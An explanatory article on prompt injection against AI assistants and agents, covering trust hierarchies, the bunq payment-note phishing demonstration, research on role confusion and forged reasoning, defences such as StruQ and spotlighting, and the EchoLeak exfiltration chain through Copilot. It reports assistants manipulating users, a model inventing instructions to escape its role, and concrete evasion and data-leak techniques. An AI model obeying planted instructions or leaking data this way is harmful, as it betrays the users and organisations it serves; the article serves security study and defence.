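# Prompt injection and poisoned retrieval in deployed AI assistants: how the attacks work, what trust they break, and how security analyses compare

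## What is prompt injection, and which text should an assistant trust?

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, such as a chatbot, an office helper that summarises mail, or an agent, which also uses tools, for example to send messages, browse the web or run code. Prompt injection is an attack that gets the model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. The attacker may be the user, or a stranger who wrote an email, web page or payment reference that someone else's assistant later reads.

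### What goes into the context

For each answer, an application sends the language model one long input, called the context, and the model works only from that input. The context usually opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, how it should behave and which tools it may call. The user's request follows. If the answer needs outside material, the application searches a mailbox, a file store, a database or the web and adds the results to the context, a step called retrieval.

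An agent's context keeps growing as it works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains the process. The model writes a message to a tool, the tool runs, and its output joins the conversation as a new message. The application then calls the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

A single context can therefore hold the words of the developer, the user, the model itself (from earlier turns) and any number of outsiders. OpenAI gives every message a role and ranks the roles. Its own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. At the bottom, under the label "No Authority", stand tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone else's message. (OpenAI's vocabulary differs a little from common usage. It reserves "system" messages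 for itself, and what most people call the system prompt is a "developer" message.)

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, draws nearly the same line. Three parties may instruct Claude: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on it, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains a demand, Claude should note the demand and then act on what the user wants. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and doubt a poor website, but it should not treat instructions from either as commands.

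The rule has an exception in OpenAI's scheme, where someone with authority can delegate it to a piece of content. A user who asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared file gives that file some authority, while a user who asks only for a summary does not. The same line of text can therefore be a legitimate instruction in one conversation and an attack in another, so a filter that checks only that line cannot always classify it correctly. OpenAI also treats all unquoted plain text in a user's message as possible instructions, so a paragraph copied from a website and pasted without quotation marks gets the same authority as the user's own words.

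Even text the model wrote itself can be untrustworthy. In September 2026 Willison, a programmer who has written about these attacks since 2022, described an OpenAI report on a model in training. According to the report, the model had summarized a long session and added invented instructions to the end, freeing itself from its role, though no outsider had touched its context. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour afterwards and called such cases extremely rare.

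Both companies are describing an aim. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude. A model learns the ranking in training and can fail to apply it.

### Direct injection, 2022

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main text model, to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and got a confirmation of receipt within half an hour. Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September, by which time the flaw was already public. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the May report and Riley Goodside with the public demonstration that September.

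Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was an instruction to print a taunt instead of translating, which GPT-3 did. He then added a warning to his instructions that the passage might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still printed the taunt.

A day after Goodside's post, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form and a carelessly written program runs it. Developers were building GPT-3 products in much the same careless way, by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string.

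On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot, Remoteli.io, that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Users got it to recite its original instructions and, in one exchange, to declare that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work. The Decoder, a technology news site, warned that the same weakness could cause serious trouble in any application that feeds users' text to a language model.

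These were all direct injections, in which the person using the assistant typed instructions that went against the developer's. The developer was the one harmed, either by embarrassment or by the exposure of a prompt it might have preferred to keep secret.

### Indirect injection, 2023

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in outside content, which the assistant reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023 and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. The researchers put instructions in a part of the page that the browser does not display, so the user saw nothing unusual, but the model received the hidden text along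 with the rest.

One of their injections directed Bing Chat to learn the user's real name and get it to the attacker. In a test session, a researcher playing the victim asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for tomorrow, then about their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked about pen names. Once it had a name, it pressed the user to click a link containing a code that it said it had made from the name. The planted text contained instructions to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it suggested no topics or techniques, so the model came up with those from the conversation.

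Greshake and colleagues also listed the ways planted text could reach an assistant. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. Pasting blurs the line between direct and indirect injection, because the victim enters the attacker's words. The sensible test is who wrote the instruction, even if someone else entered it.

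The paper proves such attacks were possible but gives little evidence of how reliably they worked. It presents individual demonstrations without success rates, and many of them ran on mock applications the researchers had built. Their attack on a code-completion tool became much less effective when they embedded it in a larger program. But the paper showed that, after Bing Chat, the victim could be an ordinary user who had done nothing odd. Until then, Greshake recalled in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay published the following month, people had used injections to leak prompts or to push ChatGPT into odd role-play.

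### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its maker's content rules, for example to explain how to build a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test, which is that an attack is not prompt injection unless someone joined trusted text with untrusted text. By this test, someone who talks a plain chatbot into writing out a forbidden recipe has only jailbroken it. Text on a web page that gets an assistant to forward its user's mail may involve no forbidden content, since forwarding mail is an ordinary task. The problem is that the request came from the web page instead of the user.

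One attack can involve both. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat's filter ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak, but it didn't catch the same sort of text when it came from a web page, and the model followed it.

Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Greshake and colleagues used "prompt injection" to include getting round content restrictions. Schulhoff, in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), says he counted jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications (2025) and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, still classify one as a type of the other. This matters to companies buying protection, because a product that blocks requests for dangerous content may not stop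 the forwarded-mail attack. Buyers can't tell from the words "prompt injection protection" on a product page which of the two it stops.

The definition also excludes some attacks that get an agent to run an attacker's file. In August 2026 Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the agent downloaded an attacker's archive and inadvertently ran a file from it. A reader objected that this wasn't prompt injection because the model had never followed a planted instruction. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

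### A transfer of two cents

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested an indirect injection on the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. bunq calls the assistant Finn, though Vissers and Van hamme do not use the name, and bunq (2025) said that Finn had answered millions of queries in two years.

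The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and puts a crafted instruction in the transfer's description field. The instruction has no effect until the victim asks the banking app's assistant for something routine, such as a list of recent transactions. The assistant then fetches the records, including the attacker's transfer, and passes them to the model, which receives the following input.

| Text | Who wrote it | What authority it should carry |
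|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions to the assistant | The bank, as developer | Directs the assistant, within the model maker's rules |
| The question about recent transactions | The customer | Directs the assistant, within the bank's rules |
| Amounts and dates of payments | The bank's own records | Informs the answer |
| Description of the €0.02 transfer | The attacker | Informs the answer, as a stranger's note on a payment |

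In the demonstration, the model treated the last row as an instruction and replied with a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app, and such a message can refer to the customer's real transactions. A customer who read the transfer description directly would have seen an odd note from an unknown sender, but the assistant's reply carried the bank's name.

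The attacker needed no malware and no access to the victim's phone. bunq had filters, and Vissers and Van hamme report that a crude injection triggered them with high confidence, but the carefully written one was hard to tell from ordinary payment text when read in isolation. The remedies discussed included keeping unneeded transaction fields out of the context and restricting the links the assistant could produce. Blue41 and the bank then checked together that the fixes worked.

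This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no real victims. They also give no success rate and do not name the model. Their company, Blue41, has a commercial interest in the story because it sells software that monitors how assistants behave, and the write-up argues that filters alone are not enough. A version on Blue41's site, which leaves out the bank's name, ends by inviting readers to book an introduction. All this is reason for caution about how easily the attack would have worked on bunq's customers at large, but it does not make the mechanism doubtful, since Greshake and colleagues had shown the same mechanism three years earlier with a different carrier.

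### Trust boundaries and trust failures

Vissers and Van hamme call what happened a "trust-boundary failure". A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of a system, and where the system should check it. Banks have long let strangers write in the description field, which was reasonable as long as the text only appeared on statements for people to read. When the assistant began reading the field too, text that had been harmless as a label entered the same context as the bank's instructions, and checks designed for labels did not cover that use.

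A trust failure is a case in which a system gives content more authority than its source has any right to. The bunq demonstration contains two of them in a row. The model let a stranger's note direct its answer, and the app then delivered that answer to the customer as the word of the bank. The second does much of the damage, because a customer who would never follow orders from an unknown payer may well follow a request from the bank. (Security engineers have an older term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its privileges, the "confused deputy", and they disagree about how well it fits.)

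Trust can fail without a lie or a forbidden action. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that recommend one of three options to a user. The attacker provided one option and could write only its accompanying text. It could not see the user's data, change the facts about any option or gain new permissions. In that text, the attacker asked the assistant, in general terms, to keep the option in focus, connect it with whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The assistant itself supplied the personal details, from information it was allowed to read.

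With GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the users, this text raised the share of episodes in which the user approved the provider's option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments, compared with neutral text. The users were simulated and the tasks synthetic, so these figures do not predict what real shoppers would do. They show that an assistant can serve the provider instead of the user without exceeding its permissions. As Wang and colleagues put it, permission to publish content about a product does not include authority to direct the user's agent.

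## Why does a language model follow instructions it finds in a document?

Software joins everything in a language model's context into one sequence of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model takes as input, and the model produces its answer from the whole sequence. Although a bank's database stores the description of a transfer in its own field, apart from the bank's instructions to its assistant, the model receives both in the same sequence. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trace prompt injection to this design in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They write that a model that works on "boundary-less streams of tokens" cannot tell the developer's instructions from a stranger's.

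A model may follow instructions in a document even when no attacker planted them. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a mock email client using one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models and told the model to summarise mail and never act on requests in it. When a message about a team-building event asked the recipient to send a confirmation, the model issued the command to send one.

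### Role markers

Applications use special tokens, or role markers, to label each message as the system prompt, the user's request, the model's own words or the output of a tool. These markers are in the same sequence as the text they label. They were first used to get the model to answer at all. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recalls that an early model given a simple sum might continue with another sum. People learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, so that the most likely continuation was a reply. Developers later replaced these words with reserved tokens that software inserts, and came to rely on them for security.

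Software can prevent outside text from adding markers by deleting anything that would turn into one, but it can't control what the model does with the text between them. An operating system stops a program from accessing memory it isn't allowed to use, whatever the program contains. A language model has no such check inside it, and *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the result to a computer that runs every instruction with full system privileges.

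Whether a passage marked as tool output carries less weight therefore depends on training, some of which makes the model more likely to obey such passages. Instruction tuning teaches a text-completing model to do what people ask. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, regard it as a main source of the weakness because it teaches the model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers then train the model further to rank its sources. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary chat logs teach some of this ranking by accident, since the model in those logs nearly always obeys the system prompt. Training can give the model a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

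Phone networks and databases had this problem before language models did. Chen and colleagues recall that early payphones signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the voice, so a caller with the right toy whistle could fake the tone and phone for free. SQL injection works in a similar way. Engineers solved both problems by giving commands a separate channel. A database can now receive the command and the customer's text as two inputs and never executes the second as a command, but today's language models have no equivalent separation.

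### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues turned the separation of instructions from data into a number. They treat a model $g$ as a function of two inputs, an instruction $s$ and a piece of data $d$. They then take a short extra request $x$ and put it once among the data and once among the instructions:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\right]$$

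Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the model's two sets of likely answers differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many combinations of instruction, data and request. The score is 0 for a model that joins its two inputs together, because it answers the same way both times, and high for a model that never acts on requests in its data.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are too many possible answers, so the researchers look for a word that shows the model has acted on an extra request. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch, and the extra request asks for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has acted on the request. The practical score considers only the cases where the word appears when the request is among the instructions, and measures the share of them where the word doesn't appear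 when the request is in the data. The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 items.

With no special measures, nine models had separation scores between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it acted on about four in five of the requests it should have ignored. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in the same family. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weak models have trouble doing two tasks at once, which this test counts as good separation.

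Telling GPT-4 which part of its input was data raised its score to 95.3%, though it still acted on hundreds of stray requests. The same step didn't help Gemma-7B. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, raised the seven open models' average score from 37.5% to 95.5%. But the share of legitimate extra requests they answered fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, so part of the gain came with a loss of usefulness.

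The untreated scores are a little unfair to the models because the test put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and developers train models to act on what users write. GPT-4 had helped to write the test items, which may have inflated its best result.

### What a model takes a passage to be

A poor score shows that a model followed instructions in data, but not why. The model may have identified the passage as data and followed it anyway, or misidentified it as the user's own words. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (June 2026), pointed readers to work by Ye and colleagues, who had examined the models' internals to find the cause.

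Researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, tool output, the model's answer, and the private reasoning that many models write before answering. They then trained a simple classifier to guess the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only from the markers' effect on that activity.

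They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. It assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That figure was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. The model's internal state followed the passage's style and hardly reflected the label.

For an agent, the danger is text that sounds like a user but arrives through a tool. Ye and colleagues tested four models on user messages from 200 real conversations, relabelled as tool output. The text still registered as the user's at 76% to 88%, and as tool output at no more than 20%.

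They also tested whether this predicts behaviour. They asked an agent to summarise web pages in which they had planted a command to send off a secret file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied, and some versions claimed that the user had written the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

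Another of their attacks used forged reasoning, a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was acceptable. Six OpenAI models ordinarily complied with at most 4% of such requests, but adding the forgery raised compliance to between 17% and over 80%, depending on the model. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). Rewriting the same argument in another style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

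Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar injections mainly because they have memorised what such attacks look like. This fits their finding that plain injections against agents succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, while adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. However, the internal measurements cover only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, all the attacked models date from 2025, and rewriting a passage in a new style may change more than its apparent author. The evidence that style matters is strong, but how far it explains injection in the largest current models is unknown.

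### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI's main defence changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and leaves the input unchanged. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on invented conflicts between sources. If a lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a user asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, the model learned to follow it. Otherwise, it learned to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. For web pages, they simply trained the model to ignore every instruction it found.

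In tests by Wallace and colleagues, the training improved resistance by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Describing the ranking in the system prompt without training the model worked far less well. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of this training at OpenAI, in which a second model attacks the one being trained. The attacker proposes a message and revises it based on whether it worked, so the attacks get harder as the target improves. A short program grades each answer, for instance by checking whether it contains a secret PIN, so the target can't earn a good grade by exploiting a lenient judge.

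After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also reached the maximum score on an internal set of fixed injections against agents. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

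A failure rate of nearly 12% against determined people is a large improvement but far from a guarantee. The rule also has a gap because, as Guo and colleagues define it, a lower-ranked instruction counts unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. A planted request to copy a stranger into a reply may not conflict with anything the developer or the user has written, so whether the model follows it depends largely on how narrowly it interprets the user's request. Wallace and colleagues had told their model to disregard unrelated instructions as well as contradictory ones.

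Ranking sources also makes a forged label more useful to an attacker, because a model that has learned to trust a label gives more weight to whatever appears under it. *When Context Gets Root* describes attacks that put forged role markers into a tool's output. The rankings are also coarse compared with the mix of sources in a real product. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels and reports that no published training recipe had gone beyond three or four.

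### Reserving a place for instructions

With StruQ, Chen and colleagues tried to give the model something like the database's two inputs. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately. A front end then puts reserved tokens between them and deletes anything in the data that could pass for one of those tokens. This half of the system is ordinary software, and it guarantees that an outsider can't write a genuine separator.

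The other half is a model trained to understand what the separators mean. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Half of the training examples were clean. In most of the rest, they hid a second instruction in the data and trained the model to ignore it.

Before this training, the most effective hand-written attack faked the end of the task and the start of a new one, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Afterwards, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time, and answer quality barely changed. Automated attacks succeeded much more often. One, which uses a second language model to draft and refine the injection, succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of near-gibberish, succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. That search represents a worst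 case because it needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't normally have for a commercial model. Chen and colleagues say that StruQ is not yet fully secure.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separators and the filter but changes the training. Each training example pairs a preferred answer, which responds to the trusted instruction, with a rejected one, which responds to the planted instruction. For example, the trusted instruction might ask for a Python function, while the data describes the function but also asks whether dinosaurs exist. Training makes the model more likely to write the code and less likely to answer the question about dinosaurs. A script can build these examples by joining strings, so nobody has to rate answers by hand. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign brought the success rate of even gradient-based attacks close to 0%. That paper is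 about breaking defences of this kind with attacks designed around them.

### Marking the outside text

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can use spotlighting, a method from Hines and colleagues at Microsoft that changes only the input. Spotlighting has three versions. In each, the application alters the outside text in a recognisable way, then uses the system prompt to explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything written in that form.

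| Mode | What happens to the outside text | Attack success with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | A symbol marks its beginning and end | Roughly halved, from about 60% | An attacker who learns the symbols can write them |
| Datamarking | A special character replaces every space | 3.1% on summaries, 8.0% on questions | Text without spaces escapes the marking |
| Encoding | A standard code such as base64 replaces the plain text | 0.0% on summaries, 1.8% on questions | Weaker models misread the code |

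Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggest placing random marks at random positions and changing them for every request, so that an attacker can't predict them from a leaked system prompt. Encoding did not reduce GPT-4's performance on most tasks, but it greatly reduced GPT-3.5's.

The figures come from 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task entirely, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. The rates would be higher under a looser count, though the researchers report the same trends.

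Spotlighting's developers say they don't clearly understand why it works, but they guess that it makes the boundary between sources more obvious to the model. Google's engineers tested a version that inserts marks into emails every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the marks help mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases, and that the method would probably work badly against attacks in some languages. If that is right, spotlighting works more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the text came from.

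*LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines marking with training. The method adds four tokens to mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts only the embeddings of these four tokens. The training favours the answer the model gave before the attack and penalises the one it gave under attack.

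Zhao and colleagues tested their method and versions of StruQ and SecAlign on the SEP items. The table gives the share of attacked items in which the model followed the planted instruction.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 86.6% |
| A written reminder in the prompt | 75.2% | 50.6% | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| StruQ, all weights retrained | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
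| SecAlign, a light form of retraining | 3.1% | 2.7% | 35.4% | 14.7% |
| Learned delimiters | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

StruQ's near-zero rates hold across models, but SecAlign's evidently don't. On Falcon3, however, StruQ's score for answer quality on these items dropped from 55.7 to 31.3, while the learned delimiters left quality intact. The position of the new tokens matters a great deal. In a simpler version of the training on Llama 3.1, the model followed the planted instruction in 33.8% of items with all four tokens at the start of the input, and in 3.4% with the tokens at the boundaries.

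These results come from researchers comparing their own method with its rivals on small models. On another test, CyberSecEval2, the learned delimiters let through between 1.8% and 12.7% of attacks. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and forges the delimiters, and fewer than 0.5% of those attacks succeeded. But they had used the same forgeries in training, and did not try the automated searches that got through StruQ more than half the time.

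### Scanning for attacks

A classifier is a separate model that examines incoming text and flags what looks like an injection, without changing the main model or its input. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new ones appear. When it flags something, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way. Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't stop all of them, and gives no detection rate. The company says guaranteed detection is still an open research problem.

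Attackers can rewrite an injection until the classifier misses it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists changes to script, formatting, word boundaries and language that keep the meaning but evade the classifier. The bunq test showed that an attacker may not need these changes, since a carefully worded payment note already looked ordinary.

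One way around this is to look for injections in the model's internal activity as it processes its input, instead of in the text. TaskTracker, a research system from Microsoft, does this. Ye and colleagues raise the related possibility of comparing a passage's label with the role the passage takes on inside the model, and raising an alarm if the two differ, but they leave this as an open question.

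### Is the weakness inherent?

Microsoft calls indirect injection "an inherent risk", and there are good reasons to agree. An assistant reads a document to inform its answer, so the text must have some influence, and users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a file. Adherence to role markers is a learned tendency with exceptions, which a patient attacker can search for. Zverev and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will solve the problem, and Ye and colleagues expect an endless cycle of new attacks and fixes for as long as models rely on memorised attacks. They think memorisation also makes models less useful, because a model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also be less willing to comply when its user makes one.

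One reply is that people confuse sources too. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, compared prompt injection to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away money or access, and observed that nobody has ever made humans infallible at recognising who is really speaking. He concluded that the attacks can't be stopped. But banks and offices function even though a good liar can fool their staff, partly because they limit what one employee can do alone. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a con artist can rarely rehearse on the victim, while an attacker can try thousands of wordings on the same model that the victim uses.

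Better training lowers the attack success rate, as Guo and colleagues show. How much that helps depends on how often the attacker can try. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. The same improvement helps far more against a stranger who can send only one email to each victim.

A model's architecture can be changed to mark which tokens are data. *ASIDE* (2025) does this by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens, so that the same word has a different internal form in a document than in an instruction. The software applies the rotation, so an attacker can't undo it by imitating the user's style. Models with this change separated instructions from data better on the measure of Zverev and colleagues, even without special safety training. They still have to learn what the rotation means, so it labels data more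 clearly but doesn't guarantee that they will treat it as data. Zverev and colleagues point out that experiments can't prove separation impossible.

Prompt injection can therefore fairly be called "inherent" in the sense that no available training or marking guarantees that a model will ignore a planted instruction. The attacks' success rate can still be reduced, and it has already fallen. Microsoft expects some injections to succeed and designs its products to limit the harm they can do.

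## How can an email or a calendar invitation lead to stolen data?

An email or a calendar invitation can lead to stolen data only if several steps all succeed. The attacker's text first has to reach the model, usually because the assistant retrieves it to answer a user's question. The model then has to follow the instructions in it, gather private data that the user is allowed to see, and put that data somewhere the attacker can read it.

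Gathering the data is often the easy part of an attack, because office assistants usually work with their users' permissions. An outsider who can't log in to a company's systems can email an employee whose assistant can open that employee's files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches the user's mailbox, stored documents and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal sites. Microsoft says administrators can stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. That limits what a thief could get, but leaves everything without a label exposed.

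### How the data leaves

Security engineers call the last step exfiltration, and Microsoft lists four channels for it. The best known is an image. Many assistants format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, which inserts a picture by giving its web address. When the answer appears on screen, the browser requests the picture from that address without asking the user. If the model has written private data into the address, the request sends the data to whoever runs the server, even if no picture exists there.

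A clickable link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. The researchers who got Bing Chat to ask for a user's name in 2023 used a link like this.

Tools provide the other two. An assistant that can write to a public code repository can publish a secret there. Even a tool that sends nothing readable can leak data if the attacker can observe whether the assistant used it. The assistant can call the tool for "yes" and not call it for "no", which reveals one bit of information each time. This covert channel is slow, since a four-digit PIN would take about 14 such signals, but a filter that looks for secrets in outgoing text would not detect it.

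Even a chatbot that can only write answers, and is not an agent, can leak data if the browser turns part of an answer into a web request.

Microsoft's policy is to close known channels deterministically, with ordinary software that works whatever the model does. When Johann Rehberger reported a theft through Markdown images, the company blocked the technique and looked for variants. It also stopped its assistants from producing certain untrusted links. Where it can't close a channel, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

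### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an assistant is at risk of this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can control, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can't steal private data from a chatbot that reads strangers' web pages but has no access to such data, or get instructions to an assistant that works only on its owner's notes.

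Willison's condition is useful because a company can check it before anyone has found a specific flaw. But the third capability, a way to reach an outsider, is easy to overlook. Copilot could not send email by itself when researchers first stole data through it, so its list of tools would have included no obvious way to reach an outsider, but the browser displaying its answers provided one. To apply the condition, a company has to consider everything that handles the assistant's output, including other services that look harmless.

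### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that one email could get Copilot to leak company data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. They called it a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only has to use the product as usual. The attacker sends the email, and later the victim asks Copilot a question about work.

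Copilot first has to retrieve the email when it searches for material. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the researchers made this more likely. Many retrieval systems give each passage an embedding, which represents its meaning as a position in space, and fetch the passages closest to the question. A long email can match more questions than a short one because the system splits it into chunks and gives each chunk its own embedding. The researchers therefore sent one long email, presented each part as a guide to a different office matter, such as leave of absence, and put the same instructions in every part.

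The researchers had considered a subtler method, which was to change random characters in copies of a text. The copies stay readable to a language model, but their embeddings can move a long way. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and an altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means identical. That was lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But the researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it searched by embeddings at all, so they couldn't work out where to place the copies. Copilot retrieved their simpler email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

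Next, the email got past Microsoft's injection classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia points out that such an email is hard to classify because it could easily be a real request to an employee. The email also asked the recipient, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it. Copilot normally names its sources, but it followed this instruction too, so the victim saw no sign that an outsider's email had influenced the answer.

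The central instruction was to put the most sensitive information from the rest of the context into a web address. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data in this way.

Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only if they were in Markdown's usual notation. Markdown also lets a writer put the address separately, at the end of the text, and the filter missed links in that form. The researchers could therefore steal data if the user clicked such a link. The same notation works for images, which the browser loads without a click.

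The attack still had to get past the content security policy Microsoft had given the browser, a list of the domains from which the Copilot page may load images. The attacker's server was not on it. The researchers searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch any other address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams worked without that step. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

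*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step of the attack with the control that failed. The description below combines that analysis with Ravia's account.

| Component | What it accepted | Why that was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Any relevant email in the user's mailbox | Outsiders can write to the mailbox |
| Injection classifier | Instructions addressed to a human reader | The model follows those as well |
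| Language model | A request in the email for sensitive data from elsewhere in the context | The sender had no right to that data |
| Link filter | A link in Markdown's less common notation | The link led outside the company |
| Browser | An image from an approved domain | The image's address contained a second address |
| Teams preview service | A request to fetch the second address | It belonged to the attacker and contained the data |

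The last three mistakes are familiar from ordinary web security, and correcting any one of them would have stopped the zero-click attack without changing the model. Reddy and Gujral also want to separate outside mail from internal documents, for instance by using delimiters to mark where the mail begins and ends. Hines and colleagues advise against this form of spotlighting. Leaving outside mail out of the context when the user asks about internal files would be a much stronger defense, but Copilot would then miss emails that users may want it to consider.

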